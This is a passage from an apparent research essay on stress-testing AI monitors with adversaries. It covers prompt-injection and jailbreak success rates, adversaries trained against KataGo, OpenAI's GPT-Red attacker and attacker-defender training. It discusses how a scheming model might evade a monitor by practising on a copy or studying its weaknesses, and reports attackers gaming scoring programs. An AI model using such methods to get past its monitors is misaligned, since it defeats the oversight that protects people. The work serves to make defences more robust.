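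In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) used searches of this kind to test whether an outsider could plant instructions in an email or calendar entry that would make Google's Gemini models send out the user's private information. They had trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such instructions. As a static test, they gave it 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

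They then ran adaptive searches against Gemini 2.5. The most effective search reached 53.6% in a test with email and 94.6% in one with calendar entries, compared with nearly 100% in both tests on the old model. The static and adaptive figures are not strictly comparable, because the static set covered a wider mix of tools and the adaptive figures are for the best attack each search found. Even so, Shi and colleagues write that the static result alone would have led them to overestimate the new model's robustness. The training had helped, especially with email, which, unlike calendar entries, was among the tools it had covered.

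The choice of search mattered as much here as it had in poker. On the calendar test, one adaptive search succeeded 94.6% of the time, a second succeeded 59.6% of the time, and a third never succeeded. All three had succeeded at least 96% of the time against the old model. A developer with only the third search would have concluded that the training had solved the problem.

In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues added eight different defences to Gemini 2.0 and attacked each with the same three searches. Each search produced a static attack when run against the undefended model and an adaptive attack when run with the defence in place. The adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one in 16 of the 24 comparisons and worse in the other eight.

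Adaptive attacks sometimes did much worse than static ones. One defence worked much like a monitor, using a separate model to read the outside data and Gemini's response and judge whether an attack had taken place. A static attack got past it 68.2% of the time, but the adaptive version of the same attack did so only 5.0% of the time, and none of the three adaptive searches did better than 14.8%. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defence gave the searches a poor signal, much as the image defences had. A tester who ran only the adaptive attacks would have missed most of this weakness. Static attacks take little effort to run and are worth keeping alongside adaptive ones, provided the tester reports the highest result.

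More recent models resist old attacks almost completely. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, June 2026) tested whether automated attacks could get Anthropic's Claude models to comply with 7,826 harmful requests. A later version added the newer Claude Fable 5.1. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response harmful.

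| Type of attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Static templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasion in one try, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The gap between static and adaptive attacks is somewhat smaller than it looks. Franco tried six static templates on every request and counted each as a separate attempt, but counted a whole tree search as one. At most 80 of the 7,826 requests (about 1%) can have succeeded with any template on Opus 4.8, and at most 17 (0.2%) on Fable 5. Per request, the tree search still succeeded at least eight times as often as the templates on Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as often on Fable 5.

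Long exchanges with the target do not seem to explain most of this difference. The search had up to three rounds, and about half of its successes against the two Fable models came in the first. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording with no feedback did almost as well as the full search. Much of the advantage may come from having a capable model write a new attack for each request. But Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, so its higher figures may partly reflect a better attacker rather than a weaker target.

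People can also find weaknesses that a fixed collection of attacks misses. In Nasr and colleagues' study of 12 language-model defences, human red-teamers succeeded in every scenario they attempted, while static attacks succeeded in none.

### Knowing the defence and getting repeated tries

The word "adaptive" covers two advantages, and an attacker may have one without the other. Machine learning researchers generally use it for an attacker that knows how the defence works, while security researchers often use it for one that attacks repeatedly and learns from each result. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive".

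In the inspection game, an attacker that has read the audit plan uses the code repository on its first try and succeeds with probability 0.8. An attacker that has not read the plan can learn by experiment that the repository is its best choice. Even if it has already ruled out email, it would have to try each of the other two channels about 100 times to have about a 95% chance of ranking them correctly, and audits would catch it about 50 times along the way.

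An attacker that is caught in training only gets a low score, so it can learn the plan by trial and error. In deployment, the first failure might lead the developer to shut the agent down. A scheming model could therefore get only a few tries, even if it has read everything about the monitor, while a trained stand-in may start out knowing nothing about the monitor but get thousands of tries. Either could be the more dangerous attacker, depending on how much the documents about the monitor reveal and how quickly trial and error works.

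A test can also assume that the attacker knows the defence but measure only what it achieves through repeated tries. He and colleagues developed a method for training agents to resist planted instructions, and they assume an attacker that knows the defence. Their main tests used two search methods, which had about 250 tries per task and learned from the agent's behaviour on each try, but neither had instructions written for this defence. The attacks succeeded against the defended agents on 0% to 10% of tasks, depending on the model and the search. This is good evidence that the agents resist persistent attackers using general methods, but weaker evidence that they resist an attacker that has studied the defence and looks for its specific flaws.

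The number of tries also doesn't determine how strong an attack is. He and colleagues ran the same two searches on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B before adding their own training. One search succeeded on half of 40 tasks, with up to 250 tries per task. The other succeeded on 92.5% of the same tasks, with up to 248 tries per task.

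## Adversaries trained to beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. Since 2022, researchers have trained attackers against it, and its developer has trained it to resist them. Each repaired version resisted the attackers it was trained against but lost to new ones that the researchers trained. A monitor repaired in the same way could also lose to new attackers.

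### How the attack on KataGo worked

Like AlphaZero, KataGo learned by playing against itself (self-play), and it uses a neural network to guide its search. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked a 2022 version of KataGo. Without search, it was competitive with top professionals, and with 4,096 visits it was much stronger than the best human players.

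The researchers froze KataGo so that it could not learn during the attack. Their adversary started with an untrained network and played KataGo repeatedly. In self-play, a program learns from both sides' moves, but the adversary learned only from its own because it was meant to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could see the network's output for any position, but not the weights, the learned numbers inside the network. A stand-in attacker would have similar access if it could run a monitor on any action without seeing the monitor's internals.

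An untrained player loses every game to KataGo and learns little from losing, which was probably also the problem for Timbers and colleagues' chess attacker. The adversary therefore trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones, and finally against the strongest version as it was given more and more search.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It learned to make KataGo pass too early, which made the adversary the winner under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule restricting when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

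The researchers trained a second adversary against the patched version of KataGo, which found a deeper weakness. It won 95.7% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits and 97.3% against the original. Extra search helped KataGo only a little. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The second adversary uses a strategy called the cyclic attack. It gets KataGo to form a circular chain of stones, then surrounds the chain and captures it. KataGo misjudges whether these chains are safe. For most of a losing game, it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

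### Strong play can hide a serious weakness

The adversary had learned how to beat KataGo and very little else. Although KataGo beats professionals, even amateurs beat the adversary.

KataGo is extremely strong by ordinary standards. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that humans can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms. For this reason, Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone head start and extra time when he played KataGo in an official match in 2026. Yet one of Wang's co-authors, an expert player, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

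Professionals and enthusiasts had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness. Thousands of ordinary games had not revealed it because opponents in those games rarely build such loops. A monitor's good record in daily use could mislead its developer in the same way if the record comes mostly from monitoring careless agents that never looked for the monitor's weak point.

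Several other leading programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, share KataGo's weakness, and human players have used the cyclic attack to beat them. But without retraining, Wang and colleagues' adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It was still predicting KataGo's replies, and its new opponents often played something else. Judged by those win rates alone, the two programs would have seemed fairly safe. Similarly, a developer who tests a new monitor with an attacker trained on a different one may miss a weakness that the two monitors share.

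### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of removing the weakness in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They had reason to expect success because the programs were far better than people at Go, an attacker could choose only among a limited number of legal moves, and people can easily teach a novice to defend against the cyclic attack.

The first defence was to add examples of the attack to KataGo's training. In December 2022 its developer, David Wu, changed the training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

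Tseng and colleagues attacked a version from December 2023, which had received more than twice as much of this training. One new adversary won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits. Another won 91% at 512 visits by a different method, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. (This version of KataGo needs only 64 visits to play above human level.)

Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 version, the first adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the second's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Its training used 9% as much computing power as KataGo's, but most of that went into the older adversary it started from. The new training took 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), less than 1% of the roughly 41,500 used to train that version of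 KataGo.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 version of KataGo as the defender and the original adversary as its opponent. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defender against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved defender. Most of the defender's training games were still self-play, to preserve its general ability, but the final defender was somewhat weaker at ordinary Go and lost 66% of its games against the 2022 version.

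In training, the final defender beat the eighth adversary about 97% of the time at 300 visits. The ninth adversary, which the defender had never played against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points on the board directly. All the programs known to be vulnerable probably used convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points and need many steps to relate distant ones. This seemed a likely cause of the vulnerability, because a loop can stretch across the whole board. The original adversary still won 2.5% of games against the new program, and after more training the adversary won 78%.

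| Defence | Old adversary's win rate | Fresh adversary's win rate | Fresh adversary's compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Added training positions (May 2024) | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | About 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

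In the last two rows, the fresh adversary faced a target that used more search than the old adversary's target did. More search generally makes a target harder to beat, so the comparison probably understates how much better the fresh adversary was.

The 467% includes the original adversary's training, and the transformer program had trained for only 563 GPU-days. The extra training against that program took about 410 GPU-days, or 73% of the program's own training. The third test therefore shows that changing the network did not remove the weakness, but it is poor evidence that finding the weakness took little compute. The transformer program was also only about as good as the top human players.

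All three fresh adversaries in the table used some version of the cyclic attack. The versions differ in the size of the loop and the shape of the stones inside it, and a person who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against them all. But the defenders seem to have learned the particular shapes they saw in training rather than how to counter the attack in general. Tseng and colleagues think self-play may be part of the cause, because a learner has little incentive to explore unfamiliar positions when its opponent chooses moves the same way it does.

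With the defences in place, none of the new adversaries did as well at high search as the original had against an undefended KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues found that successful attacks took more computing power. But a developer who looked only at the old adversary's results would have thought the problem almost solved.

### When the adversary gets stuck

Three of the nine defenders in the arms race seemed to have become robust, because the adversaries trained against them in rounds five, six and eight did poorly whenever the defenders had 16 visits or more. If the project had stopped after round five, the researchers would naturally have concluded that the defence had finally worked.

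The ninth adversary started from the eighth adversary and then trained only against the ninth defender, but it beat every earlier defender too, including those from rounds five, six and eight, even when they had thousands of visits. So winning attacks on these three defenders existed, and the adversaries trained against them had failed to find any.

Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three adversaries had become stuck in local minima. Training improves a player in small steps, so the player can settle on an attack that no small change improves, even though a very different attack would work much better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that each adversary kept refining the first attack that partly worked.

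They present this as their best guess. Two of the three adversaries also had little training, about 300 GPU-days each compared with 1,005 for the ninth. Lack of training is a weaker explanation for the round-five adversary, which had 862 GPU-days. The three defenders may also have been harder to attack, meaning that an adversary needed longer to find a winning method. That would help a defender, but it would not protect it from an attacker that already had such a method.

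This is the clearest known case of a weak stand-in making a defence look good. The adversaries were rewarded for winning, so they had the right aim. They had the same access as the ninth adversary, played the real game, and could play it as often as their training allowed. Of the five premises a monitor test needs, only Skill failed, and nobody could have told that from the low win rates alone.

The ninth defender provides a second example. Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against it, neither of which had seen the earlier defenders.

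| Adversary | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---:|---:|
| First extra adversary | 81% | 4% |
| Second extra adversary | 91% | 5% |
| Ninth adversary of the arms race | Not listed | 59% |

The ninth adversary won more than ten times as often as the two extra adversaries against the same defender with the same amount of search. A tester who had only those two would have concluded that more search makes the defender nearly safe.

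It is hard to tell from an adversary's progress whether it is stuck. The original adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found an attack that worked against high levels of search. One of the two extra adversaries improved steadily and then stalled, and Tseng and colleagues could not say whether it had reached its limit or was about to make a similar jump. In another run, they started the adversary from KataGo's own network, so it already played superb Go. They gave up after its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps.

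Testing every adversary against every defender exposed the stuck adversaries. Developers of monitors could do the same by keeping old versions of the monitor and running each new attacker against all of them. This takes little compute compared with training an attacker. If a new attacker easily defeats a version that had passed its own test, the earlier test was too weak. But the check works only once somebody has trained a better attacker.

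### How things stand

Later work has reduced the weakness in Go programs without removing it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a network that alternates convolutional layers with transformer layers. They played it against the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings, which came from recorded games and already had a loop on the board. The mixed network lost 24% of these games, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network.

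This is a real improvement, but it was measured against an old adversary, which had trained against KataGo and did not adapt to the new network. That adversary still won almost a quarter of the games. The three defences that Tseng and colleagues tested had all done better than that against old adversaries before losing to new ones.

Other researchers have tried to make the search less likely to get stuck on a single weakness. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) looked for weaknesses in a program that plays simulated football. The method divides the pitch into 160 areas, sorts situations by which area the ball is in, and records those in each area where the program falls furthest short of other players. Covering every area produces a varied list of failures, but the method does not repair them.

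Wu considers the underlying problem in KataGo unsolved. In a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he said that adding more examples by hand has corrected the vast majority of the positions KataGo used to misjudge. But the size of the loop, the space inside it and the state of the surrounding groups can combine in so many ways that some combination will still defeat the program. The network seems to need examples of almost every variation, whereas people often grasp the idea from a few.

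KataGo has since moved to transformers as well. According to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from AI Sensei, a company that offers KataGo analysis, the new networks are significantly stronger and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. That may well include some fights over loops. But the earlier transformer program also lost to a new adversary, so the new design alone is not a good reason to think the weakness is gone.

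### Testing a monitor with fresh adversaries

The Go results are a strong argument for testing monitors with new adversaries. At the same level of search, the May 2024 version of KataGo lost 3% of games to an adversary whose attacks it had trained on and 75% to the next adversary. A developer who tests a monitor only against attacks it has trained on will learn almost nothing about how it handles new ones.

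It is worth using a fresh adversary's successes to improve the monitor, but that adversary is then no longer fresh, so the developer needs a new one to test the improved monitor.

This takes a lot of compute. In the arms race, training the defender took 282 GPU-days in total, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A developer with limited compute will be tempted to train the attacker less, and Tseng and colleagues limited the adversaries' training in rounds six and eight for this reason.

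One fresh adversary is also not enough, because the adversaries that got stuck were fresh too. For example, the round-five adversary failed to beat its target even though no defender had trained against it. It helps to train several adversaries from different starting points. The adversaries that did well against high levels of search had all started from older successful attackers, while the adversary that got KataGo to give away stones had started from a much earlier one that did not yet use the cyclic attack. A developer who always continued from the previous attacker might never have found that second weakness.

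### How far Go resembles monitoring

Go differs from monitoring in ways that affect how far these results apply to monitors. Some differences suggest that monitors are at greater risk than KataGo was, and others suggest they are at less risk.

Go has exact scoring, so training can reward an adversary for winning. A stand-in attacker's success is often harder to judge. If it plants a subtle flaw in a program, testers may not know whether the flaw would ever do harm. Poor scoring makes training less effective, so a stand-in is more likely to be weak, and its failure to get past a monitor is less reassuring. Scoring caused trouble even in Go. One adversary prolonged 59% of its training games to the move limit, where the computer scored the unfinished board. Tseng and colleagues worried that it was winning games it would have lost if play had continued, so they counted the games that reached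 the limit as losses.

The adversary could also lose any number of games while it learned. A scheming model that has never practised against a monitor might be more like the original adversary when it first played ELF OpenGo and won 3.5% of games. At that rate an attacker would fail about 28 times on average before its first success, and a developer would probably shut it down long before then. The monitor has less of an advantage if the scheming model can practise on a copy of it or learn about its weaknesses in some other way. Wang's co-author needed only the records of the adversary's games to learn an attack that had taken the adversary over 2,000 GPU-days to develop.

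A Go player can choose among at most 361 points on the board, or pass. An agent that writes code has vastly more options, so a monitor could have weaknesses in more places, and a stand-in would find it harder to search them all. A test that finds no weakness is therefore less trustworthy than it would be in Go. However, unlike the Go adversary, which started from nothing, a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge about software and can reason about where a monitor might fail, which should make its search more efficient.

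A monitor has two advantages that KataGo lacked. Its attacker has to do harm while appearing harmless, whereas a Go adversary only has to win. Many harmful actions are hard to disguise, so fewer of the attacker's options would work. Developers can also change a monitor as soon as they catch an attack, while KataGo stayed frozen throughout each attack on it.

KataGo was far better at Go than the adversaries that beat it. A monitor, by contrast, may have to watch a model more capable than itself, which would favour the attacker.

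## Language models trained to attack, and models trained to resist them

AI companies have begun to train language models to attack other language models, much as the Go researchers trained adversaries to attack KataGo. The largest published case is GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026 and used to make its own models harder to trick. GPT-Red attacks agents rather than the monitors that watch them, but anyone who trains an attacker to stand in for a scheming model will face many of the same problems. Prover-verifier games are closer to monitoring because researchers train a model to get wrong answers past an AI checker.

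### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text a model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes earlier work that used reinforcement learning to look for weaknesses in the company's browser agent.

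The usual way to make a model resist such attacks is to train it on a collection of them. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain that these collections are small, so models quickly learn the particular patterns in them and stay vulnerable to an attacker that adapts. An attacker that is itself learning can keep supplying new examples. Each round of GPT-Red's training has six steps:

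1. The training system picks a task, such as answering a question from search results, and a defender, the model that will do the task.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could have planted text, such as one of the search results, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send out (simulated) private data.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version.
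4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not reach. A rejected attack scores zero.
5. The defender does the task with the final attack in place. GPT-Red scores if it reaches its goal, and the defender scores if it resists the attack and finishes the task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

GPT-Red learns through a form of self-play, but it trains against separate defender models that learn at the same time, whereas KataGo plays against itself. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning a reward, so GPT-Red has to find new ones.

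GPT-Red gets a lot of information about its target. It usually receives the user's latest message and the text it is about to replace. After a query, it sometimes receives a full record of what the defender did, and often the probability the defender assigned to each word. Its queries are limited in number but useful. In an experiment with an untrained attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that a series of attempts, each informed by the last, succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts, and that this advantage grew with the number of attempts.

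GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training took about as much compute as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a production model. Wallace and colleagues call this training run the largest documented for safety.

### How well GPT-Red attacks

To compare GPT-Red with people, Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from a 2025 competition in which human red-teamers had planted instructions for AI agents. They replaced the human attacks with ones written by models and tested the new attacks on GPT-5.1.

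GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it had to write a single attack without trying it out. It did much better when it could query the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures as 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for the human testers.

Part of that gap comes from the queries and part from the training. The comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 with query access best shows the effect of training. GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 after the same number of queries, and it also tended to make more queries.

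Wallace and colleagues warn that the result does not show that GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general, because people may find kinds of attack or whole scenarios that GPT-Red did not explore. The comparison used fixed scenarios, so it could not have measured this. GPT-Red discovered one type of attack that was new to OpenAI, but another research group found it independently at about the same time.

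In a second test, GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 that had not been trained to attack each made three runs against a version of OpenAI's coding agent running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. The test used ten data-theft tasks that GPT-Red had not trained on. The attackers could choose which task to attack next and apply lessons from one task to another. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

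This matters for monitor tests because many developers use a capable model with instructions to stand in for a scheming model. If OpenAI had run only GPT-5.5, its progress would have levelled off and the remaining tasks would have looked safe, even though they were not safe from a model with the same starting abilities that had been trained to attack.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. This is one case, and a vending machine is not a hard target, but it shows that an attacker can practise on an imperfect copy and succeed against the original. A scheming model that could build a rough copy of its monitor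 might do the same.

*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that by September GPT-Red had also found planted instructions that agents copied into their own emails and files, so the instructions could spread like a computer worm. OpenAI saw this only in simulation and plans to train future models to resist it.

### Why simpler versions collapsed onto a few attacks

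OpenAI had found in earlier research that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that do not work. GPT-Red's developers ran into the first problem in self-play with a single defender, where the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack, a failure called mode collapse.

For example, suppose attack A succeeds 60% of the time against one defender and attack B succeeds 10% of the time. The attacker soon uses A every time and stops exploring B. Then suppose we add a second defender, against which A succeeds 5% of the time and B 50%. If the attacker meets both defenders equally often, always using A succeeds 32.5% of the time and always using B succeeds 30%. An attacker that first queries the defender to identify it, then uses the more effective attack, succeeds 55% of the time. Training therefore rewards the attacker for keeping both attacks and for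 studying its target.

Wallace and colleagues found that this worked, especially when the defenders resisted different attacks. In one experiment they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender.

Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a fixed defender. These attackers improved mainly against the defender they had trained on. They did worse against unfamiliar defenders and were more likely to end up using only a few attacks. The paper gives no figures for this experiment.

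This is a reason not to train an attacker on a frozen monitor, the standard way to look for a best response, if the attacker has to work against any new model, as OpenAI wanted. A developer who is about to deploy one particular monitor only needs an attacker that is good against that monitor. The greater danger is collapse, because an attacker that has settled on one method measures the monitor's weakness to that method only. A sensible compromise would be to train a general attacker against many monitors and then train copies of it further against the finished monitor.

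In smaller self-play experiments, Wallace and colleagues tested attackers saved at different points in training against defenders saved the same way. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones, whichever defender they faced. This is a good sign, because the same kind of test exposed the stuck adversaries in Go. But all the attackers came from the same run, so the test would not reveal a weakness that they had all missed.

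### Variety and gaming the score

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to attack target models whose weights stayed fixed. The attacker receives a goal in plain language, such as making the target produce insults, and writes a request meant to achieve it. During training, a language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, using a list of yes-or-no questions that a larger model had written for that goal.

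Training raised the attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the goals used in training, and from 21% to 29% on unfamiliar goals, such as getting the target to write malware. A version trained against a different target reached 38% on the unfamiliar goals. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because a language model judged the familiar goals and simple pattern-matching programs judged the unfamiliar ones. The attacker still showed signs of having specialised, since success on familiar goals was highest after three passes through the training data, while success on some unfamiliar goals peaked earlier and then fell.

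Padmakumar and colleagues measured variety by how similar the successful attacks were to each other. The untrained model's attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best of the trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones tended to produce more varied attacks.

They then tried rewarding the attacker directly for variety. In one setup, the attacks became more varied than the untrained model's and worked better on unfamiliar goals, but slightly worse on familiar ones. When they added the same reward to what had been their best setup, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. GPT-Red's developers also describe its attacks as highly varied, but they base this on reading the attacks and report no comparable measurement.

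An attacker can also learn to satisfy the scoring without doing what the testers meant. Padmakumar and colleagues saw this in early versions trained on one goal at a time. Some attackers repeated an example from their own instructions. One attacker that was supposed to obtain malware learned to ask vaguely for a security script, because the detector counted any program code as a success. The researchers found no significant gaming when they trained on many goals with varied questions for the judge, though the detectors still mislabelled some results.

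OpenAI's attackers did similar things. In one exercise, the defender was told not to use symbols, and an attacker won by asking it to reply in Chinese, because the scoring program rejected Chinese characters. Such wins are technicalities, like the first KataGo adversary's wins under computer scoring rules.

False successes make a monitor look worse than it is, but they can also lead testers to overrate it. If an attacker can get the maximum score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, training gives it no further reward for finding a real weakness. Testers who later discard the false successes may be left with few real ones and wrongly conclude that the monitor is strong.

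### What the result against GPT-5.6 measures

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios and could query it, fewer than 4% of the attacks succeeded. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 also failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model as its user.

These are large improvements, but the main test used the same attacker whose attacks had trained the defender. KataGo also did well against adversaries it had trained against, then lost to new ones. Comparisons with earlier OpenAI models are also flawed, because the company had used GPT-Red's predecessors to train every production model since GPT-5.2. The direct-injection tests have a similar problem, since five of the six benchmarks that Wallace and colleagues list consist of attacks from OpenAI's own attackers.

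To make the tests harder, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's saved attacks by how often they had succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some sets of tasks and the entire coding-agent domain out of training, and replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | New attacker? | Attacks adapted to GPT-5.6? | New scenarios? | Result |
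|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacking in the competition scenarios | No | Yes | Yes | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Attacks and tasks held out of training | No | No | Some | Model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Replayed human attacks | Yes | No | Yes | No real successes |

On the held-out tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted most attacks even in kinds of work where it had never practised resisting them, which suggests it had not merely memorised the situations in its training. But all the attacks came from GPT-Red, so the results do not show how the model would handle an attacker that used different methods. GPT-5.6 also did much worse on these tasks than the headline figure. It failed nearly half the time on the hardest set, although scoring errors explain some of the failures.

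The human attacks did come from a different source, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, although the scoring program wrongly marked one as a success. But people wrote these attacks in 2025, before GPT-5.6 existed, so they could not adapt them to it. Static attacks like these may miss weaknesses that adaptive ones would find, as happened with Gemini 2.5.

No row of the table has "yes" in all three columns. The table lacks a test by an adversary trained after GPT-5.6 was finished. GPT-Red could adjust its attacks to GPT-5.6 during the test, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI could train it further against the new model, which would take much less compute than starting again. The Go results are a reason to also train an attacker from a different starting point, in case GPT-Red has blind spots that further training would preserve.

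Outsiders cannot do this with GPT-Red because OpenAI has decided not to release it, according to *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026). There is good reason to withhold it, since a general-purpose attacker would be useful to criminals. But independent testers therefore have to build their own attackers, which may be weaker but would at least be new to the defender.

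The 4% is probably too high in one respect. OpenAI ran the test without the other safeguards on its deployed models, so a real attacker would face more obstacles.

### Comparing the training attacker with outside attackers

A smaller project shows how misleading it can be to judge a defender by the attacker it trained with. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026, first released in December 2025), Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues trained small attacker and defender models together, then tested the defenders with attacks not used in training. The attacker rewrites a request to mislead the defender, which is supposed to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones.

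Earlier researchers had treated this training as a zero-sum game and used a single model for both sides. Paulus and colleagues rejected both choices. In a zero-sum game, the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, so it can succeed just by making the defender produce gibberish. They therefore reward the attacker only when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A developer who rewards a stand-in for a scheming model whenever the monitor fails could have the same problem. The developer can avoid it by rewarding the stand-in for the harm done, because gibberish does no harm.

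The researchers kept the attacker and defender as separate models because a defender that can write harmful attacks on request is unsafe. Training one model in both roles can also teach it to refuse to write attacks.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded, before and after the defenders' training. PAIR and TAP are standard methods in which a language model rewrites a readable request in response to the target's answers. GCG uses the target's internals to find strings of characters, often meaningless to a person, that make the target comply.

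| Attack | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacker from the training | 55.6% | 11.3% | 34.4% | 9.7% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |

The training clearly helped the defenders resist attackers they had not been trained against. PAIR and TAP succeeded about as often as the training attacker, so its success rate was a fair estimate of the defenders' vulnerability to readable attacks.

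GCG was an exception. Before training, the training attacker succeeded about 90% as often as GCG against Qwen and 80% as often against Llama. Afterwards, it succeeded only 45% and 40% as often. Both defenders had become safer, but the training attacker had become a much less accurate measure of their remaining weakness. Paulus and colleagues aimed to defend only against readable text, and GCG needs access to the model's internals that most outsiders lack. But a developer who had no reason to rule out such an attacker, and who relied on the training attacker's results, would have underestimated GCG's success rate by more than half.

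Paulus and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs to learn more effective attacks. They trained another Qwen defender against an attacker that learned only to write its attacks in the correct format. On one benchmark of fixed attacks, the success rate against this defender was 5.1%, compared with 4.7% against the defender trained with an improving attacker. The difference was larger on two other benchmarks, where the rate rose from 8.5% to 16.6% and from 10.3% to 15.0%. Training against an attacker that keeps improving therefore helps, but even a weak attacker provides much of the benefit.

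The choice of judge made a bigger difference. A judge that compared two answers and picked the better one worked well. When the judge instead scored each answer separately, the scores during training looked better, but attacks on the finished defender succeeded two to four times as often. Paulus and colleagues think the models had learned to exploit the judge.

### Training a model to get wrong answers past a checker

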